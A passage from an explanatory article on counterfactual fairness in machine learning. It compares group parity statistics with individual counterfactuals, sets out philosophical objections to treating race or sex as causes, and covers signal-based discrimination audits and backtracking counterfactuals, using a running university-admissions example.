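For each kind of bias, the statistic that the theorem picks out has the smallest gap. This is a useful check of the mathematics, but the researchers created each bias themselves, so they knew which graph applied.

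The theorem assumes that the group and the outcome don't affect each other, and that nothing else causes the group. It also assumes that N contains all the information a record has about the outcome, apart from the group itself. The university's test score doesn't meet this last assumption, because it combines the group's ten points and the applicant's U in a single number.

Inferring counterfactual fairness from a matching group statistic also requires assuming faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel. This assumption is hard to defend for a predictor trained to satisfy the statistic. Suppose the university shortlists everyone who scored between 60 and 70. If U is normal with a standard deviation of 10, the list includes 34 per cent of each group, and the rule never uses the group. But an applicant who scored 65 and is on the list would have scored 75 in the other group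 and been left off. Anthis and Veitch propose enforcing counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group fairness, which could find rules like this one.

### Parity among people with the same hidden trait

In May 2026, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* showed that, under certain assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a stricter group statistic: parity among people who share a hidden trait V, such as academic ability. For every value v, the predictions for people with V = v must have the same distribution in each group.

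The proof follows from how the paper defines a counterfactual.

1. Calculate v from the person's record and group.
2. Change the group, keep v, and draw a new record from the people in the new group who have the same v.
3. Apply the predictor to that record.

The counterfactual prediction therefore has the same distribution as the actual predictions for people in the other group with the same v. The paper also redraws the noise when the group stays the same, so it compares the two groups' distributions of predictions at v.

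The choice of V determines how strong the criterion is. If V includes everything in a person's background, nothing is left to redraw, and the predictor must treat each individual the same in both worlds. If V includes nothing, the counterfactual is a random member of the other group, and the criterion becomes demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's equivalence would then be exact, but only because the counterfactual keeps nothing about the person.

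A simulation in the paper shows how much the two kinds of parity can differ. V lies between 0 and 1, and a feature that closely predicts the outcome equals V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other. As in the university's reflected equation, the same trait helps people in one group and hurts people in the other. Enforcing ordinary parity shifts the groups' predictions towards each other by half a unit each, but people with V = 1 still get an average prediction of 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. This rule left a quarter of the original unfairness, while the paper's method left essentially none, with an 18 per cent larger error.

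In the law school data, the result depended on how the researchers estimated V. The ordinary parity rule removed 91 per cent of the measured unfairness between Black and white students when they used Kusner and colleagues' knowledge model, but appeared to make it more than 16 times worse when they used an autoencoder. One possible reason is that the autoencoder's estimate of V contained information about race.

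A developer can use this result without equations for the rest of the record, but must know a lot about V. V must be independent of the group, and the developer must be able to calculate it from the record and group. Any remaining differences between people must be due to chance, which would be drawn again if a person's group changed. The paper treats the formula for V as known, and concedes that bias may persist if the formula is poor or V is related to the sensitive attribute.

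### When a statistic can refute fairness and when it can establish it

A group statistic can show that a predictor is not counterfactually fair if the causal assumptions imply that every fair predictor would pass the same test. The parity check meets this condition when the group is independent of people's backgrounds in the data and no causal route is permitted. Otherwise, a fair predictor may fail the check because of hidden common causes, selection or a permitted route, as several did above.

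Passing the check proves much less than failing it, a point Bhadane and colleagues make about tests for direct discrimination at Berkeley. If men's and women's admission rates differ within departments, and there are no hidden common causes, the decisions are unfair. If the rates match, Bhadane and colleagues call fairness "undecidable". In one of their examples, a coin toss decides each application, but the result is reversed for women who apply to one department and men who apply to the other. Both departments admit half the men and half the women, yet changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department the same would reverse every decision.

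For parity to establish counterfactual fairness, the university needs assumptions that connect each person's two scores. It can assume that the score is a single continuous variable, that everyone would keep their rank in the other group, and that within each group the prediction never falls as the score rises. Parity then ensures that people with the same rank get the same prediction in both groups, so changing someone's group would leave their prediction unchanged. The university can check the last assumption from its own formula, and the shortlist of scores between 60 and 70 would fail it, but it can't tell from its records whether people would keep their ranks.

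## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause at all

Even if everyone would keep their rank, calculating a counterfactual score assumes there is a fact about how an applicant would have scored in the other group. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny this for race and sex. They argue that a social category partly consists of the features that fairness graphs show as its effects, such as people's schooling, their choice of subject and how others treat them. On that view, no causal model, however complete, can supply the counterfactual record.

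### Does a cause have to be something we can change?

An older objection rests on the slogan "No causation without manipulation", coined by the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin. It means that a cause must be something an experimenter could at least hypothetically do to a person. Nobody can assign a driver's race at the moment of a police stop, and changing it at birth would alter so much of the driver's life that the stop might never have happened.

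Pearl and others reply that something can be a cause even if practical limits keep us from experimenting on it. An ethics board would forbid an experiment that made people smoke, but we know what such an experiment would involve. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts this reply and bases her objection on what race is.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, explains that manipulation still matters because the important question is whether race could vary independently of a person's other properties. If changing a person's race meant changing everything else about them, we couldn't tell whether race caused an outcome or was merely evidence for it.

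### Causing a feature and consisting of it

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the objection for sex in five steps, using the graph of Berkeley admissions.

1. In a causal model, each variable's equation describes a separate mechanism, which could change without altering the others. This assumption is called modularity.
2. An arrow from sex to choice of department therefore implies that sex would exist, and would keep its other effects, even if men and women chose the same departments.
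3. As a social category, however, sex partly consists of such patterns. Where people regard maths as a male subject, that is part of what being a man or a woman means.
4. Changing the pattern would therefore change the category, and could also change how admissions staff respond to it.
5. The mechanisms are not separate, so we have no reason to trust a calculation that changes one and keeps the rest.

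The third step depends on the distinction between causing something and being what it is made of. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later, but two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom don't cause a water molecule, because together they are the molecule.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. A causal graph could include belief in the Resurrection and attendance at Mass as causes or effects of being Catholic, but "Catholic" means little without them. One Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing the category. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the category would change, yet a modular model would leave the other effects of being Catholic unchanged.

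Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the view that sex is a social category of this kind by considering what makes discrimination wrong, though they don't attempt a full defence of it. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it isn't comparable to sex discrimination, because earlobes have no wider social meaning. It would become comparable if society steered people with attached earlobes away from maths and treated them as unsuited to it. They conclude that the patterns labelled "indirect effects" in a causal graph make the direct effect discriminatory.

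The earlobe example shows why such patterns matter morally, but it doesn't show that they are parts of the category. Malaria matters because it causes fevers, yet the fevers are effects of malaria, not parts of it. The third step therefore needs support from a theory of what sex is.

It also matters that counterfactual fairness changes only one applicant's group and leaves society as it is. Changing one applicant from a woman to a man would not stop maths being a male subject. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine such changes for individuals, but say that individual cases matter only for what they reveal about categories in general. That is reasonable in a study of society, but less convincing when the question is whether a university treated a particular applicant fairly.

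### What would stay the same about one person

Kohler-Hausmann's argument about race presents a harder problem for individual counterfactuals. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy wears white make-up and discovers that a bank will lend him $50,000 without identification. The make-up changes how others see him. Asking how his life would have gone if he had been white is a different question, because living as a black man in the United States shaped every aspect of him from birth. She compares it to asking how a country would differ if it were Germany instead of Uruguay but otherwise identical. No country remains to compare once we remove its history, institutions and language.

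Holding U = 5 fixed in both worlds assumes that something about the applicant means the same thing in either group. If Kohler-Hausmann is right, there may be no correct choice between 75 and 65, however much data we have.

This is more plausible for some characteristics than for others. Whether a pupil seems confident or insolent may depend on the pupil's race or sex, but a month of birth means the same thing in either group.

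Kohler-Hausmann would replace the counterfactual test by defining discrimination as acting on or reproducing an aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires an account of what the category consists of and a theory of what is fair, and she deliberately leaves both open. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what makes up a category, but don't explain how to train or test a predictor with one. A developer who accepts their criticism therefore has no ready substitute for counterfactual fairness.

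### The theory of race behind the variable

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that users of these counterfactuals seldom say what they take race to be. They distinguish three views:

- Essentialists define races by inherited biological features.
- Sceptics deny that races exist.
- Constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, which are still needed to fight injustice.

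Some critics argue that a sceptic, who denies that race exists, has nothing to change in a counterfactual, and that a constructivist can't separate race from the purpose of fighting injustice. They reject the remaining view, essentialism, as scientifically outdated.

This argument dismisses constructivism too quickly. Someone can believe that societies assign people to races and still ask how a society would have treated a person if it had assigned them to a different race. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping a person's other features the same, which is the flip-test reading rather than the formal definition.

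Their practical advice doesn't depend on those arguments. They list questions for developers to answer before using a counterfactual, including which theory of race they have adopted and why, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning race into a variable. They also ask how a developer knows which features don't depend on race, which anyone using the non-descendant rule has to answer.

### Splitting race into parts

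One reply is to study components of race that someone could change. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, offer two ways to interpret a regression that includes race. The more modest interpretation concerns how much inequality would remain if early-life socioeconomic conditions had the same distribution in every racial group. They explain in a *Rejoinder* (2014) to commentaries that this kind of interpretation doesn't require imagining a change to race itself.

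The more ambitious interpretation concerns the joint effect of several components of race. VanderWeele and Robinson list skin colour and other physical features, the parents' physical features, genetic background and cultural context. This interpretation requires that all of these could hypothetically be manipulated and that researchers adequately control for confounding.

The university could apply the modest version to advanced courses. In the earlier model, members of group 1 take two more courses on average, which accounts for six points of the ten-point gap between the groups. If members of group 0 took as many courses as members of group 1, the gap would fall to four points. The university can calculate this without supposing that anyone's group changes. But the result is an average, so it doesn't provide a counterfactual for any one applicant.

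Kohler-Hausmann asks why the remaining effect of race should stay the same after such a change. The four points might exist because the test assumes knowledge that is more common in group 1. If group 0 took the same courses, that knowledge might become as common there. The calculation is therefore more reliable for a scheme that helps a few pupils than for a reform of every school.

One form of the objection is that race has many aspects, no single intervention obviously controls them all, and therefore no aspect of race can be a cause. Silva dismisses this in a footnote as an "old favorite zombie", and is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. Kohler-Hausmann's argument is different because she doubts that the aspects would keep their effects once separated.

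Silva also quotes a remark that many statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that either affects SAT scores. This point about motives hardly applies to Kohler-Hausmann, who wants courts to take a broader view of discrimination.

### Changing the signal that a decision-maker sees

Another reply is to imagine changing what the decision-maker perceives instead of changing the applicant. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the effect of perceived race. An employer learns an applicant's race at a particular moment, so researchers can treat the applicant's life before that moment as fixed.

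Weinberger refines this proposal. The tester takes a signal that reliably indicates a person's category, such as race, changes it to the value it would have for another category, and observes whether the decision changes. For instance, the tester replaces a name on a résumé, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American, because survey respondents didn't perceive them that way.

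Researchers can also compare decisions made with and without knowledge of a person's race. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police can't see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity in stops during the day would suggest that officers use race when they can see it.

None of this requires race to be biological or identical to its signals. Weinberger compares race to a painting's authenticity, which raises its price by social convention. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a tester can change the label and observe what buyers offer.

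Signal tests avoid the constitutive objection because the tester doesn't have to imagine the same person living another life. They still require judgement about what else to hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann points out that an employer may interpret identical high school diplomas differently, knowing that segregation left many black pupils with worse schools. She accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, but attributes their force to a moral conviction that people with those credentials deserve the same treatment. Weinberger agrees that choosing which signals to change involves moral judgement.

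The method becomes less clear as the number of signals grows. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man copied Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman copied Donald Trump's. Many audience members liked the male Clinton less than the original. This doesn't prove that viewers had ignored Clinton's gender, because they may interpret a smiling man differently from a smiling woman. Adjusting the smile would raise the same question about every other gesture. Weinberger concedes that the claim of discrimination has no clear causal interpretation when the list of signals is open-ended.

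Even a clean test is narrower than counterfactual fairness, because it leaves the rest of the application unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most causal researchers define the effect of race as the effect of perceiving it, and commonly equate that effect with disparate treatment. They warn that studies that equate the two could be used in court to establish or discredit claims of discrimination.

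### Which fairness methods the objection affects

The constitutive objection applies directly to methods that use structural equations to calculate what a person's record would be if they belonged to another group. It also applies to transport pairs if the developer treats a person's counterpart in the other group as the same person, but not if an auditor uses the pairs only to compare different people.

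Path-specific methods depend most heavily on modularity, because they require an applicant to count as a member of group 1 along one causal route and group 0 along another. According to a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World, these methods still switch race at the top of a causal diagram and let the effects flow down. Predictions for a hypothetical fair world, such as those of Nabi and Shpitser or FairPFN, are also vulnerable, because removing a forbidden route for everyone could change what the category means.

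The objection to treating race or sex as a cause doesn't apply to demographic parity or to tests that flip a data field, because neither requires assuming that group membership affected anyone's life. Kasirzadeh and Smart's request for a theory of race still applies, because someone has to decide who belongs to which group before comparing averages or changing an entry.

The non-descendant rule needs only a small amendment to exclude features that help make up the category as well as those it causes. If choice of department is part of what sex is, it isn't strictly an effect of sex, and a developer who followed the original rule literally could use it as a safe feature.

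### Keeping the causal laws and changing the background

In 2024, Lucius Bynum, Joshua Loftus and Julia Stoyanovich proposed an approach that avoids changing anyone's race. It leaves every structural equation intact and uses backtracking counterfactuals to identify what different background conditions would have led to a different outcome.

*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) illustrates backtracking with a factory where two production lines obey the same stop signal. Both lines have stopped, and the question is whether line B would have kept running if line A had. An intervention changes only line A, so line B still stops. With backtracking, line A could have kept running only if nobody had given the signal, so line B would have kept running too.

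Backtracking still faces the constitutive objection if the question is about a change of group. In the running example, nothing causes A, so the smallest change that puts the applicant in group 1 alters only A's background variable, and the score is again 75. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich avoid the objection by keeping the person's race fixed and asking what would explain a different outcome for that person.

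Many backgrounds could produce the desired outcome, so Liu and colleagues choose the one that requires the least change. Let μ be the distribution of a person's possible backgrounds given their record, and let M be the set of backgrounds that would produce the outcome in question. They look for the distribution q on M that minimises

W₂²(μ, q),

the average squared distance between actual and alternative backgrounds under the cheapest pairing.

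Take the applicant in group 0 who scored 65, with

M = 2A + V and X = 60 + 4A + 3M + W,

where M is now the number of advanced courses, V = 1 and W = 2. To reach 75 without changing group, the applicant needs 3V + W = 15. The nearest such background is V = 4 and W = 3, or three more courses and one more point from other factors.

The university can also compare the groups. Someone with an average background, V = W = 0, scores 60 in group 0 and 70 in group 1. To reach 75, someone in group 0 therefore needs a change three times as large as someone in group 1 does. This comparison shows a disadvantage without moving anyone between groups, but it doesn't test whether a prediction would stay the same if a person's group changed. It also assumes that V and W mean the same thing in both groups, which Kohler-Hausmann would question.

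The method requires a lot of causal knowledge. Liu and colleagues assume that the graph, the equations and the distribution of the background variables are known, and they test their algorithms only on simulated models.

The user must also decide how to measure distance. In the example, one course counts as much as one point of W. If the university instead measured V in points, at three per course, the smallest change would be five points from courses and five from W. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, requiring the background variables to stay independent reduced two equally likely outcomes to one.

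However, comparing the sizes of these changes doesn't depend on how each person's scores in the two groups are related. In the simpler model with a single background value U, an average member of group 1 needs U to rise by 5 to score 75. Under the reflected equation, X = 70 − U, U must fall by 5. The required change is the same size, but the person would have to differ in the opposite way.
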